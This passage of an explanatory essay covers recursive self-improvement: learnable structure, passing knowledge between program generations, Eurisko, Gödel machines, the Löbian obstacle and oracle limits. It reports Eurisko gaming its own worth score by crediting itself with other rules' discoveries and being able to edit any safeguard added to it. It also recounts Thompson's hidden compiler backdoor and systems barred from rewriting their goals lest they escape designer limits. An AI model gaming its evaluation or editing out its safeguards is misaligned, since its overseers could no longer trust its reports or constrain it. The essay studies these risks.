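| 15 | Simple repeating pattern | Errors quickly reached their minimum | Little | Little |
| 30 | Apparently random row | No progress | As much as possible | Almost none |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable patterns | Errors fell slowly and kept falling with more computing | Moderate | A lot |

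Rule 15 is easy because it sets each cell to the opposite of its left-hand neighbour's value. After 48 steps the reversals cancel out, and the row has only shifted 48 places. Rule 30 scrambles the row so much that the models could learn nothing useful from it.

Given the starting rows, all three sets of results have tiny Kolmogorov complexity, because eight bits specify the rule and a short program can apply it. Generating each set also took about the same amount of computing. But only rule 54 gave the models much to learn. So computing can produce learnable structure from a simple starting point, but it can just as well produce something trivial or useless. A closed chain that only generates more data is not guaranteed to learn from it.

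Another experiment with rule 54 shows why a limited learner needs this structure. Some models predicted the final row directly, while others wrote out intermediate rows first. With less compute, the direct models did better, probably because they learned how patterns in the row move and collide. Above a certain amount of compute, the step-by-step models suddenly overtook them and the measured epiplexity dropped. Finzi and colleagues think these models had learned to apply the simple rule itself, which made knowledge of the patterns unnecessary. Chess strategy is similarly useful because it replaces a search that would take too long.

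What a model learns this way can help with other tasks. Finzi and colleagues trained some models on records of online chess games that gave the moves first, and others on records that gave the final position first. The models that saw the position first had to work out moves that could have led to it, and data in this order had higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, these models were about as good as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

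Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure will be useful for a particular task. Their theorem also guarantees much less epiplexity than they measured. It shows only that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which is very slow. The evidence that computing can create a lot of useful structure comes mainly from experiments and from systems such as AlphaZero.

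*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models that set, solve and mark their own tasks. Tasks that are too easy contain little to learn, and those that are too hard look like noise. The model therefore has to keep finding tasks between these extremes as it improves, and it may need more weights or more computing time to learn from them. Liu and colleagues argue that even a well-designed loop will eventually run out of things to learn without new information from outside.

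### What computing can reveal and what it cannot

Computing can reveal what a program's code and data already imply, such as faster ways to sort a list, the factors of a number, good chess moves and the proofs of theorems. If they don't imply a fact about the world, the program has to observe it or learn it from a source that has. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) distinguishes more computing, which changes our access to what fixed data imply, from new observations, which change the information itself.

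What a closed chain can discover depends on what its first program contains. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but not the winner of next year's world championship. Even a complete set of physical laws would leave out many facts about our particular world. Yudkowsky suggests that the laws of physics might fit into about 500 bits and generate the entire universe, but that picking out the Earth within it would take vastly more information. A program that contained only the laws would still need observations to find out where it was.

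A program can start with little information and still come to know a lot if it can learn from the world. Mahoney estimated that the human genome contains about 10 million bits, but that a brain can learn about a billion. Most of what a person knows therefore can't come from the genome alone.

Observation can also be the better way to learn facts that a program could calculate in principle. The laws of physics and a full description of a feather, the air and the room may determine where the feather will land, but it is much easier to drop it and see.

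## What must one generation pass on to the next?

Whatever a program learns, by computing or by observing, is lost with the program unless its successor receives it. The obvious way to pass it on is to state it in the successor's source code, but a successor can also inherit things its source code doesn't state, as the programmer Ken Thompson showed with a compiler.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) uses the example of a C compiler that is itself written in C. Programmers type "\n" in a piece of text to start a new line, and the compiler replaces it with the number that stands for a new line. In the compiler's source code, the rule for this is in effect "for \n, output \n". This apparently circular rule works because an older compiler, which already contains the number, translates the new one.

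Suppose we want to add "\v", which stands for a vertical tab:

1. We add "for \v, output \v" to the source code. The existing compiler rejects this, because it has no number for \v.
2. We look up the vertical tab in a table of character codes, find the number 11, and change the line to "for \v, output 11". The existing compiler accepts this and produces a new compiler.
3. We install the new compiler and change the line back to "for \v, output \v". The new compiler accepts it and fills in the 11 by itself.

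The source code no longer mentions 11, but every later compiler in this line contains it. Thompson called this "as close to a 'learning' program as I have seen". Someone with the source code but no working compiler would have to look the number up again.

A running program can hold knowledge that its source code does not. Neural networks are an extreme case. The code that trains a language model contains no facts about the history of France, but the weights it produces contain many.

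Faults can pass on in the same way. Thompson also planted code in the compiler that made the login program accept a secret password. A second piece recognised the compiler's own source code and inserted both pieces again. He could then delete them from the source, and compilers built from the clean source would still contain them. So reading a successor's source code is not enough to find out what it has inherited.

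### Four things to inherit

A program that is meant to continue a chain of improvement needs four things from its predecessor. For W, the program in our earlier example that writes sorting programs, they are:

- **A description of the system:** W's own code, in a form that a later program can copy and edit.
- **Knowledge of the task:** the best sorting programs so far, and facts such as which lists take longest to sort.
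- **Knowledge of how improvements are found:** which kinds of change tend to help, and which ones W has already tried without success.
- **The standard by which "better" is judged:** the definition of sorting, and the rule that fewer steps are better.

*What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) distinguishes the rules a system follows, the mechanisms that change those rules, and the criteria for keeping a change. In a neural network, these are the weights, the code that adjusts them, and the score that the adjustments are meant to improve. Koch treats a system's model of itself separately, because a system can change itself without one. Ordinary training, for example, adjusts weights without any account of what they do.

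Without the description, W can still run, but no later program can rebuild or edit it. W is then like von Neumann's machine without its tape. A system may also need a model of itself to plan. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes a control system designed to grow from a small "seed" of human-written code. The system must model itself so that it can predict its own reactions and adapt its plans to the computing time available.

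If a program doesn't pass on what it knows about the task, its successor has to start the search again. This may only cause a delay, since a better improver might find in a day what took its predecessor a week. Observations are harder to replace, because no successor can go back and measure last year's weather.

If one generation passes on, say, a good sorting program but not its knowledge of how to find improvements, the next generation will repeat its predecessor's mistakes, so the process isn't recursive.

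A missing or damaged standard is the most dangerous defect because the system can't detect it from within. If W's successor inherits only the requirement that the numbers in the output ascend, it will accept a program that returns an empty list, and a more capable successor will find that program sooner. For a related reason, Nivel and colleagues did not let their system rewrite its own motivations, since it might then escape the limits its designers had set.

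A fixed standard can also lead to what Chen and colleagues call "frame lock-in", in which a system makes real, steady progress towards an objective that is no longer worth pursuing. The system can't detect this from its own measurements, because they are all based on the old objective. Koch's division suggests a partial solution. A system has to keep some criterion fixed while it judges a change, but it can revise that criterion later if it has another one to judge the revision by.

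### Eurisko: rules that rewrite rules

Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, the program that won a war game and later stalled, was an early attempt to build up knowledge of how improvements are found. It grew out of the failure of his earlier program, AM (Automated Mathematician). *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that AM started with 115 concepts from set theory, the mathematics of collections, and several hundred heuristics for exploring them. It then found numbers, addition, multiplication and primes.

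After about 200 discoveries, AM began to produce nonsense, such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat concluded that the heuristics he had written for sets didn't suit numbers. AM kept learning mathematics, but its method of discovery stayed the same. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown also attribute AM's limits to its inability to find new heuristics for the fields it discovered.

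Lenat stored heuristics in the same way as other concepts, so that rules for changing concepts could also change rules. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes each heuristic as a record with many labelled slots, including the conditions for using the rule, the actions it takes, and a score for its worth. When a heuristic was one large block of code, small changes to it almost always produced something useless, whereas changing a single slot usually produced a new rule that at least made sense.

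One of Lenat's examples shows how Eurisko could learn from a bad change to its own rules:

1. A heuristic called H12 had worked many times. Another heuristic recommended generalising anything that often succeeds, so Eurisko added "generalise H12" to its list of tasks.
2. H12 used several conditions, joined by "and", to check whether it might be relevant. A further heuristic replaced the "and" with "or".
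3. The new version claimed to be relevant much more often, but it was never truly relevant more often than before. Eurisko deleted it.
4. Eurisko then wrote several rules that would each have prevented this mistake, such as one against ever replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. Most of them were probably too broad, so Eurisko followed each one only some of the time and recorded the results. That rule and a variant of another became permanent.

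In Traveller, the war game that Eurisko won, players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand and supplied a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated a battle, and looked for differences between the winner and the loser. It turned these differences into possible design rules, tested them in further battles, and used the rules that passed to guide the next designs.

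After about 10,000 battles, Eurisko had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most opponents had about 20 ships, each with one enormous gun. In its first tournament battle, Eurisko lost 50 ships but destroyed 19 of its opponent's 20, and it later won the 1981 national championship.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982, which made many of Eurisko's best designs illegal or useless. Eurisko won again, this time with a fleet of mostly fast ships with no armour. Lenat told Johnson that the final rules appeared only a week or so before the tournament, too late for a search as long as the first year's. But Eurisko still had its general heuristics, including one for choosing nearly extreme designs. This is good evidence that it had accumulated methods as well as designs, although the evidence comes from one game and Lenat's own account.

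Lenat also did a lot of the work. Each morning he read the overnight results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs, but it overlooked the value of some, which Lenat noticed. He also removed errors that would have wasted a lot of computing time. He was its teacher and part of its evaluator, so the victories don't show how far it could have got without him.

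Eurisko also had trouble with its standard. One of the first heuristics it wrote soon reached a worth of 999 out of 1,000. Lenat found that after other rules made valuable discoveries, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko's rules could edit all of its code, including any safeguard he added, so he eventually put a small part of the program where the rules couldn't change it.

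Eurisko's progress was much weaker in mathematics. In about 500 hours it evaluated a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them as interesting, but it produced no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that mathematicians had already found most of what was easy to find, or that he had stored the mathematics too rigidly. Eurisko could improve its heuristics, but not the main control code that chose what to work on and which heuristics to apply. Lenat had hoped it would improve that code too, but its changes there always caused bugs.

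In *Discovery Systems* (1987), Haase partly rebuilt AM and Eurisko and offered a more general explanation for why discovery programs stall, which is that they need to use their new concepts to make further discoveries. In AM, one heuristic converted lists of the same length into identical rows of symbols, which Lenat named "numbers". The heuristic recognised only a few kinds of pattern, all fixed in advance, and could find no further structure in the numbers it had made, and AM used it only once. A successor can have the same problem if it inherits a result in a form its own methods can't use.

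### What carries knowledge between AI systems today

Developers of current AI systems can pass knowledge to a successor in several ways. Some work only if the successor has the same architecture, meaning the number of units in its neural network and how they connect. This restriction matters because a better architecture is one way a successor can improve.

| Carrier | What it mainly passes on | What survives a new architecture | What gets lost |
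|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Description of the system, including its training method | Most of the code, after some editing | Everything the old model learned in training |
| Weights, copied or trained further | Knowledge of the task | Usually very little | Most of what the weights hold |
| Distillation | The old model's behaviour | Behaviour on the inputs used in training | Behaviour that those inputs don't bring out |
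| Generated training data | Facts, examples and worked answers | All of the text | Anything the old model didn't write down |
| Skill libraries | Procedures for particular tasks | Procedures, if the new agent has the same tools | The experience behind each procedure |
| Written notes | Results, reasons and failed attempts | All of the text | Details that nobody recorded |
| Test suites | The standard | All of the tests | Qualities that the tests don't measure |

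A system that rewrites its own scaffold, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, passes on improvements as source code. The weights of its language model are inherited separately, much like the character code 11 in Ken Thompson's compiler, which remained in the compiled binary after it was removed from the source.

Copying a network's weights is exact and takes little compute, and the copy can do whatever the original could. Developers can also train the copy further, so the successor starts with its predecessor's knowledge, although new training may overwrite some of it. But a weight usually has no meaning in a network with different connections. Developers can sometimes enlarge a network and keep the old weights, but a network with a very different design generally has to learn from scratch.

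Distillation avoids this problem by training the successor on its predecessor's outputs. A language model writes text piece by piece and gives every possible next piece a probability. For the sentence "The capital of Australia is", the predecessor might give 90% to "Canberra", 8% to "Sydney" and almost nothing to "banana". An ordinary training example shows only that the next word was "Canberra". In distillation, the successor can learn to match all the probabilities, so it also learns that "Sydney" is more plausible than "banana".

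The two models can have completely different architectures, though matching probabilities directly is easiest if they divide text into the same pieces. If they don't, the successor can instead train on text its predecessor generates, which people can read and filter first. In either case, the successor learns only from its predecessor's outputs on the chosen inputs, including its mistakes.

Chen and colleagues describe a form of distillation in which the same model is both teacher and student. The teacher sees extra information, such as the solution to a problem, and the student learns to match the teacher's outputs without seeing it. They conclude that this training passes on bias as efficiently as ability. A model that has seen the solution tends to write shorter, more direct text. The student may copy this style instead of learning to solve the problem, and its training can then become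 unstable.

A skill library is a collection of written procedures, often with code, that an agent can load when it needs them. Its value depends on how well the procedures are written. Chen and colleagues report that, on a test called SkillsBench, skills written by people raised agents' success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while skills written by language models brought no measurable gain. Researchers have since developed ways for models to test and revise their skills. A shared library also needs checking, because one harmful skill can affect every agent that uses it.

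What one generation passes on is useful only if the next can find the relevant part. In *Phronix* (2026), an agent searches a catalogue of stored skills before it first attempts a task. If fewer than two match, it treats this as a gap in its knowledge and does research first, and later tasks on the same subject can use the results. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) points out that agents need lasting notes even if the model never changes, because they lose their working context between sessions.

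Test suites are the easiest of these to reuse, because they check what a program does, not how it works. The same thousand lists can test a sorting program written by any version of W. But a test suite doesn't show how to find a better program, and a successor may eventually pass every test, after which the suite can no longer rank further improvements.

### Does knowledge of how to improve accumulate?

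Companies often update a language model through repeated rounds of training. Each round may improve the model without teaching anyone how to run the next round better. *Repeated post-training is not Self-improving* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "scientific amnesia". A training pipeline with this problem might keep trying settings that have already failed, or have to rediscover ones that worked.

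Lin and colleagues, who work at Meta, looked for this problem in a small language model that they trained to write code. Each round showed the model pairs of answers and adjusted it to favour the better one. The next round started from the resulting weights. They compared five ways of choosing the training settings, such as how large each adjustment should be, and recorded the model's best score in each round:

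| How the pipeline chose its settings | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.500 | 0.562 | 0.438 |
| Fixed schedule that ignored earlier results | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.688 |
| Best settings from similar earlier rounds | 0.625 | 0.562 | 0.500 |
| Statistical search based on earlier results | 0.562 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Small language model with a memory of earlier rounds | 0.688 | 0.500 | 0.625 |

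Four of the five scored lower in the third round than in the first. Only the fixed schedule, which couldn't learn from experience, improved.

But this is weak evidence of amnesia. The researchers ran each method only once, and three of the four declines were about one sixteenth, the smallest difference between any of the scores. The problems were also easy in the first round, hard in the second and of medium difficulty in the third, so a lower final score might reflect harder problems. When they repeated the experiment up to three times per method, reusing the best earlier settings had the highest average score, but the differences were too small to distinguish any two methods. In another experiment, with a different kind of problem in each round, only three runs were completed, and only the one using the language model with a memory improved.

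Lin and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and don't claim that any method is best. They recommend checking whether each round makes the next one easier, as well as whether it produces a better model.

Records of failed attempts might help the next generation, but researchers rarely publish them. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) analysed 24,008 attempts by AI agents at a set of AI research tasks and found that failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the cost. Published papers also omit details needed to reproduce the work. A set of 23 machine-learning papers fully specified only 45.4% of the 8,921 details that experts considered necessary for reproducing them.

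Liu and colleagues then tested whether a better record helps the next researcher. They gave two agents the same working solution to a task and asked them to improve it. One agent also had a conventional write-up of the solution, while the other had a detailed record of earlier attempts, including dead ends. Liu's team removed any earlier attempt that had already beaten the starting solution, so neither agent could copy a better answer. Each agent had up to eight hours and $50 of computing.

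On all five tasks, the agent with the record made a useful first move sooner. On one task, it found a good approach in nine minutes, while the other agent took more than six and a half hours to notice it. On another, the agent without the record tried an approach that the record listed as a dead end, gave up on it, and tried it again hours later.

The agent with the record did better on three tasks and worse on two. On the first of those two, it stuck to a design the record recommended, while the other agent found a way to compress the data that the record didn't mention. On the second, it tried many of the alternatives in the record, while the other agent spent the full eight hours refining a single design. When the researchers repeated these two tasks with an older, weaker model, the agent with the record did better on both.

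Five tasks are too few to show how common either effect is, but the pattern makes sense. A record helps most when it contains ideas that the agent wouldn't have found itself. A more capable agent may do better with its own ideas, and the record can draw it away from them. This is a particular problem for a chain of improving programs, because each successor inherits notes from a less capable predecessor and might succeed with approaches that failed before.

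Liu and colleagues suggest labelling each entry with the kind of model that produced it, so that a stronger successor can give old conclusions less weight. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* recommends prompting an agent to rethink the problem when its progress stalls. Agents can also get stuck for reasons other than inherited notes. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents handled the engineering in two research projects, but when the evidence went against their ideas, they made small adjustments instead of trying a new approach.

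## Can a program prove that its successor is better?

Unlike W's test suite, a proof can cover every possible list. A program could adopt this stricter standard by replacing its own code only after proving that the replacement is better.

### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a program in 2003 and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel. *Gödel Machines* describes two parts that run side by side. A problem solver does the machine's ordinary work and may do it badly at first. A proof searcher looks for ways to improve the software.

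The searcher starts from axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. They describe:

- how each instruction changes the computer's memory
- the machine's own starting code
- what its designers know about the environment, including any probabilities
- the goal, as a formula that scores each possible future and counts the cost of computing

The search then works as follows:

1. The searcher writes a candidate rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the searcher.
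2. It tries to prove from the axioms that running this rewrite now gives a higher expected score than leaving the code as it is. Schmidhuber calls this statement the target theorem.
3. If it finds a proof, the machine runs the rewrite. If not, the search continues.

The proof doesn't have to calculate either score. Schmidhuber suggests it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worth the moment it takes to make the change. The machine also can't just switch to a goal that gives huge rewards for nothing, because it would first have to prove that the switch scores higher by its present goal.

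Schmidhuber's main theorem is that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", in the sense that making it is better than keeping the current code and continuing to search. The target theorem therefore compares the rewrite with waiting for anything the searcher might find later. Someone selling a house by this rule would accept an offer only after proving that it beats waiting for other buyers. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the new program is the best possible one, or that the machine will ever find a rewrite.

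The theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning they never lead to a contradiction. But consistent axioms can still be false, so a robot whose axioms wrongly state that its battery lasts forever might prove that a disastrous rewrite is useful.

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. Its designers would need axioms that are true of the hardware and the environment, yet strong enough to prove theorems about the machine's whole future. The search is also extremely slow. Schmidhuber's searcher tries programs that write proofs, and each extra bit in a program's length halves its share of the search time. If the shortest program that writes the required proof is 100 bits long, the search could take about 2^100 (roughly 10^30) times as long as running that program alone.

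Schmidhuber calls this search optimal in a limited sense, because the factor stays the same however hard the problem is. He points out that the machine could later rewrite its searcher to reduce the factor, but it would have to find the first proof with the original, slow searcher. AI systems are much better at finding proofs now than in 2003, so a modern version could start with a better searcher, though it would still need the axioms.

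### No program can judge every change

Even with good axioms, a program can't judge every possible rewrite. The general reason is Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. For any such property, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it, unless all programs have it or none do.

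W's sorting programs show why this applies to improvement. Suppose W's current program sorts every list correctly except those that contain the same number twice. Suppose also that someone has written a judge, J, which examines any proposed replacement and always says correctly whether it is better, meaning that it sorts all the lists the current program can sort and some that it can't. Now take any program Q that runs without input:

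1. We write a replacement, N, that first runs Q, ignores the result, and then sorts its list correctly.
2. If Q eventually stops, N sorts every list, so it is better than the current program.
3. If Q runs forever, N never starts sorting, so it is worse.
4. J's verdict on N therefore tells us whether Q stops.

J can't exist, because it would answer this question for every program Q, and no program can do that. If one could, we could write a program that obtains its own text, as Kleene's theorem allows, finds out whether it will stop, and then does the opposite.

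This rules out a judge that is always right and never answers "don't know", but a program can still judge many particular changes. The limit also doesn't apply if "better" means a higher score on a thousand lists with a minute for each, because a program can run that test.

Schmidhuber's answer to Rice's theorem is that a Gödel machine ignores any rewrite it can't prove useful. It will therefore miss some real improvements. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that covers basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. These can include statements that a rewrite is useful. For some environments and goals, the machine can't prove that any rewrite is useful.

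Schmidhuber adds that if no proof exists, humans can't do much either. That is too pessimistic. People often adopt a change without proof because it worked in trials.

### Why a program can't simply trust an equal

A further problem is that a program can't predict everything a more capable successor will do. If it could, it would already be as capable. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) discusses this as the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge.

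Trust in the successor must therefore rest on how it makes decisions. *Vingean reflection* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played the world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew how it searched for them, so they had good reason to believe that its moves were aimed at winning.

A program that relies on proofs might reason similarly that its successor acts only on what it can prove, that what it proves is true, and that its actions will therefore be good. But the program can't use this argument for a successor whose proof system is as strong as its own. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) calls this problem the Löbian obstacle.

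The obstacle comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a proof system that includes basic arithmetic, and let S be any statement. To trust T about S is to accept that if T proves S, then S is true. Löb's theorem states that if T can prove this about S, then T can also prove S itself. The argument takes five steps:

1. Assume that T proves "if T proves S, then S is true".
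2. With the same trick that lets a program print its own code, we write a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then S is true".
3. Suppose that T proves L. T can confirm its own proofs, so it also proves "T proves L". Together, these two results let T prove S. By step 1, S is then true.
4. Step 3 shows that if T proves L, then S is true. T can carry out this reasoning itself, and the conclusion is exactly L. So T proves L.
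5. T can confirm that proof too, so it proves "T proves L". Combined with L, this gives S.

The argument works for any statement S. If T trusts itself about "0 = 1", it proves that 0 = 1, and if it trusts itself about "burning down the laboratory is at least as good as doing nothing", it proves that too. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can trust itself about a statement only when it can already prove it. A consistent T therefore can't have the general trust in itself that the program's argument needs, even if the successor is an exact copy.

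Adding the missing trust by hand could go wrong, as *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows. Suppose a program's only goal is for a button to be pressed at some time. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice again. It reasons that if it waits, its later version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, and the button never gets pressed.

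Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. A program that uses only the standard axioms of mathematics, known as ZFC, can't prove that its later self is trustworthy, so it avoids the paradox by pressing the button at once. But for the same reason, it can't approve obviously safe changes to itself.

This is a problem for the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber argues that a proof of the target theorem also covers every later rewrite that the present one makes possible. That is correct if the machine finds such a proof, but Fallenstein and Soares argue that the proof would be very hard to find with a design like this. Even Schmidhuber's example of a faster searcher may be less simple than it looks, because finding rewrites sooner is useful only if they are good, and the machine can't prove in general that whatever it proves later will be true.

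### Proposed ways round the obstacle

The simplest workaround is to give each successor a weaker proof system. Let T0 be ZFC. T1 adds axioms stating that whatever T0 proves is true, T2 adds the same about T1, and so on. A program that uses T7 can trust a successor that uses T6, which can trust one that uses T5. The successors may be faster and better in other ways, but after seven rewrites the program uses T0 and can't justify another successor this way. Fallenstein and Soares find this approach unsatisfactory.

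They consider another solution more promising. It uses an endless series of theories, each of which can prove that the next one's theorems are true, but only for statements that a checkable condition holds at every time. An example is "for every time *t*, the AI has not destroyed the world by *t*". A program that uses these theories can justify any number of rewrites. "Someone will eventually press the button" doesn't have this form, because no finite amount of waiting could show it to be false. A goal based on rewards can have the right form if later rewards count for less and less, since the program can then calculate how much the remaining rewards could matter.

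The restriction is necessary. Yudkowsky (2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong about an endless series of theories in which each proves that everything provable in the next is true. Such theories can be true only of number systems with extra elements larger than every ordinary number. One of these theories may prove that the button gets pressed at some step, even though that step never arrives.

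One can also change the rules of reasoning. Löb's argument assumes that a reasoner accepts what follows from its beliefs, knows what it believes, and believes every theorem of its logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when used for agents that reason about themselves, and offers two new logics that avoid the obstacle.

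Few researchers expect real AI systems to base all their decisions on formal proofs. MIRI's *New report* (2015) describes proofs as the best formal model then available for reasoning about a smarter successor, not as a realistic design. Many researchers have tried replacing certainty with probability, but this doesn't automatically remove the difficulty. According to Fallenstein and Soares, one early system that used probabilities had almost the same procrastination paradox.

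Later work is more encouraging. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a program that estimates whether statements are true and can revise its estimates when given new arguments. The paper says it is plausible that such a program could trust itself, since Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents that maximise their expected score would preserve their properties in their successors.

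Even if probabilistic trust works for one step, small doubts can add up over a long chain. If each successor has an independent 1% chance of a lasting fault, the chance that 100 successors all avoid one is about 37%. A long chain would need much greater confidence at each step, or some way to detect and repair faults later.

### Turing's endless chain of theories

The series that starts with T7 becomes weaker at every step. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Alan Turing had already studied a chain that becomes stronger. His chain is the clearest mathematical example of a series of successors, because we can say exactly what each one can prove that its predecessor couldn't.

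Let A0 be a consistent theory of arithmetic. Gödel showed that A0 can't prove its own consistency, so we can make a stronger theory, A1, by adding the axiom "A0 is consistent" to A0. A2 adds "A1 is consistent" to A1, and so on. Each theory proves something the one before it couldn't, and building it requires no external signal. But the gain is modest, because a short program can write all these axioms and anyone who believes A0 is true should accept them.

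The chain can continue past the finite stages. We can combine A0, A1, A2 and so on into one theory. This theory can't prove its own consistency either, so we can add its consistency as a new axiom and continue. Mathematicians use ordinals to number the stages that come after all the finite ones, which is why Turing called his systems ordinal logics.

To state that the combined theory is consistent, we first need a finite description of it, such as a program that lists A0, A1, A2 and so on. Many programs produce the same list, and Turing found that the choice between them matters. Take Goldbach's conjecture, G, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes:

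1. We write a program that lists A0, A1, A2 and so on, but checks another even number before each step. Let B be the theory that combines everything on its list, and let B+ be B with the added axiom "B is consistent".
2. If the program ever finds an even number that breaks the conjecture, it adds B+ to the list. Kleene's theorem allows the program to refer to its own list in this way.
3. B+ can now prove G. If G were false, B+ would be on the list, so B would prove its own consistency. Only an inconsistent theory can do that, but B+ has an axiom stating that B is consistent. So G must be true.

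This proof needs no substantial number theory. The same method works for any true statement that every number passes a certain check, provided a program can carry out the check, so the chain seems to produce such knowledge without any real mathematical work.

But if G were false, B would be inconsistent and B+ would prove anything. Before we accept B+ as the next theory, we need to know that the program lists only A0, A1, A2 and so on. It does so only if G is true, so our choice of program already assumes the answer.

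The logician Solomon Feferman took this further in 1962 by adding stronger statements of trust at each stage. He showed that every true statement of arithmetic is then provable in at least one of the possible continuations. In the same year, he and Clifford Spector proved that some routes through all the stages still don't lead to a proof of every true statement. No program can identify exactly which descriptions of stages are legitimate, so a program can't reliably choose the route. Turing thought this choice required intuition, and his paper also introduced the idea of an oracle.

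*Biological arrow of time* (Prokopenko, Davies and colleagues, 2024) uses the theory of such extensible systems to interpret the growing complexity of living things. In this account, organisms encode patterns that arise from their interactions with the environment. Evolution therefore has a source of new information that Turing's chain lacks.

### Particular proofs, fixed checkers and tests

Despite these results, a program can still prove particular improvements. For example, W could prove that one new program sorts every list and takes fewer steps than the old one, even though no method can judge every candidate.

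A program can also change a great deal without proving that its successor is trustworthy. In the model Fallenstein and Soares use, an untrusted "suggester" proposes an action and a proof that the action is at least as good as a safe default, such as doing nothing. A simple checker then confirms the proof or falls back on the default. A designer could let the system replace its suggester freely but never its checker. The new suggester's proposals would have to pass the same check, however clever or badly flawed it was.

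*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) likewise suggests limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. If the code that checks successors is fixed, the program can rely on the designer's trust in that checker and doesn't have to prove that it is trustworthy. But the checker then can't improve, and it can enforce only requirements that someone has stated precisely.

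Most real systems rely on tests instead of proof, as Zhang and colleagues report. Schmidhuber had earlier worked on programs that changed their own learning methods and undid any change that wasn't followed by a lasting rise in their rate of reward. But he saw a basic weakness in testing. If the goal is to collect as much reward as possible over a lifetime, a complete test of one program takes the whole lifetime, leaving no time to try another. A proof could settle much sooner whether a program is better, while a shorter test can miss harm that appears only after it ends.

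## When does a self-improving program need a teacher or an oracle?

A test can tell a program which successor is better only if something supplies the right answers, as the programmer's test suite did for W. Whether a chain of programs could do without such help depends on what we mean by "need":

- A program may need help in principle, because no program could solve the problem alone.
- It may need help to learn a particular fact, even if it could easily use that fact once it knew it.
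- It may need help to know that it has finished learning, even if everything it has learned is correct.

### What rewriting can't change

In his 1939 paper on chains of theories, Turing imagined "a kind of oracle" that could settle certain mathematical questions. He said only that it could not be a machine. He then described an ordinary computing machine that can also write down a question, enter a special state, and continue in one of two ways depending on the oracle's answer. Theorists now call this an oracle machine, and they often give it an oracle that decides whether a given program will ever stop (the halting problem).

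An oracle that can tell whether any program eventually stops could settle Goldbach's conjecture. We could write a program that looks for an even number that breaks the conjecture and stops if it finds one. If the oracle answers that this program never stops, the conjecture is true.

Turing proved that even a machine with his oracle cannot answer a similar question about every machine with the same oracle. The proof is essentially the same as for ordinary programs. A machine with a stronger oracle could answer that question, but it could not answer the corresponding question about every machine with the stronger oracle.

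*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) proves that a program can't get past such a limit by rewriting itself. Let A be whatever source of answers the program has at the start, which may be nothing. Let C(A) be the set of all yes-or-no problems that some program can solve with A's help, always finishing and always giving the right answer. The self-improving program may replace its problem solver, evaluator, improver and even the interpreter that runs its code, any number of times. Any problem the whole process solves was in C(A) from the start.

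To prove this, we write one fixed program that stores the complete state of the self-improving system as data and carries out each change exactly as the system would. When the system runs its latest solver, the fixed program runs it too and gives the same answer. So the fixed program can solve everything the self-improving system can, using the same resources. If the system starts without a way to solve the halting problem, it cannot gain one by rewriting itself.

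Storing an oracle's answers doesn't let a program solve the halting problem after it loses access to the oracle. If the program stores the answers to a million halting questions, its table covers only a million of infinitely many programs, and its programmer could have written the same table into its code at the start. While the connection lasts, though, even a very simple program can solve the whole halting problem by passing every question to the oracle.

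The ceiling in this theorem is very high, because even with no oracle, C(A) contains every problem that any computer could solve with unlimited time and memory, including finding the best move in every chess position. A laptop with enough memory has the same ceiling as the largest data centre. The theorem therefore doesn't limit how fast a program can improve or how useful it can become. In Lu's example, a program with a slow method for some problem keeps adding answers to a table, so the range of questions it can answer quickly grows forever, although its ceiling stays the same. The theorem also doesn't imply that a program needs people to improve, since nobody has shown that people can solve the halting problem.

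### Evaluators that do the hard part

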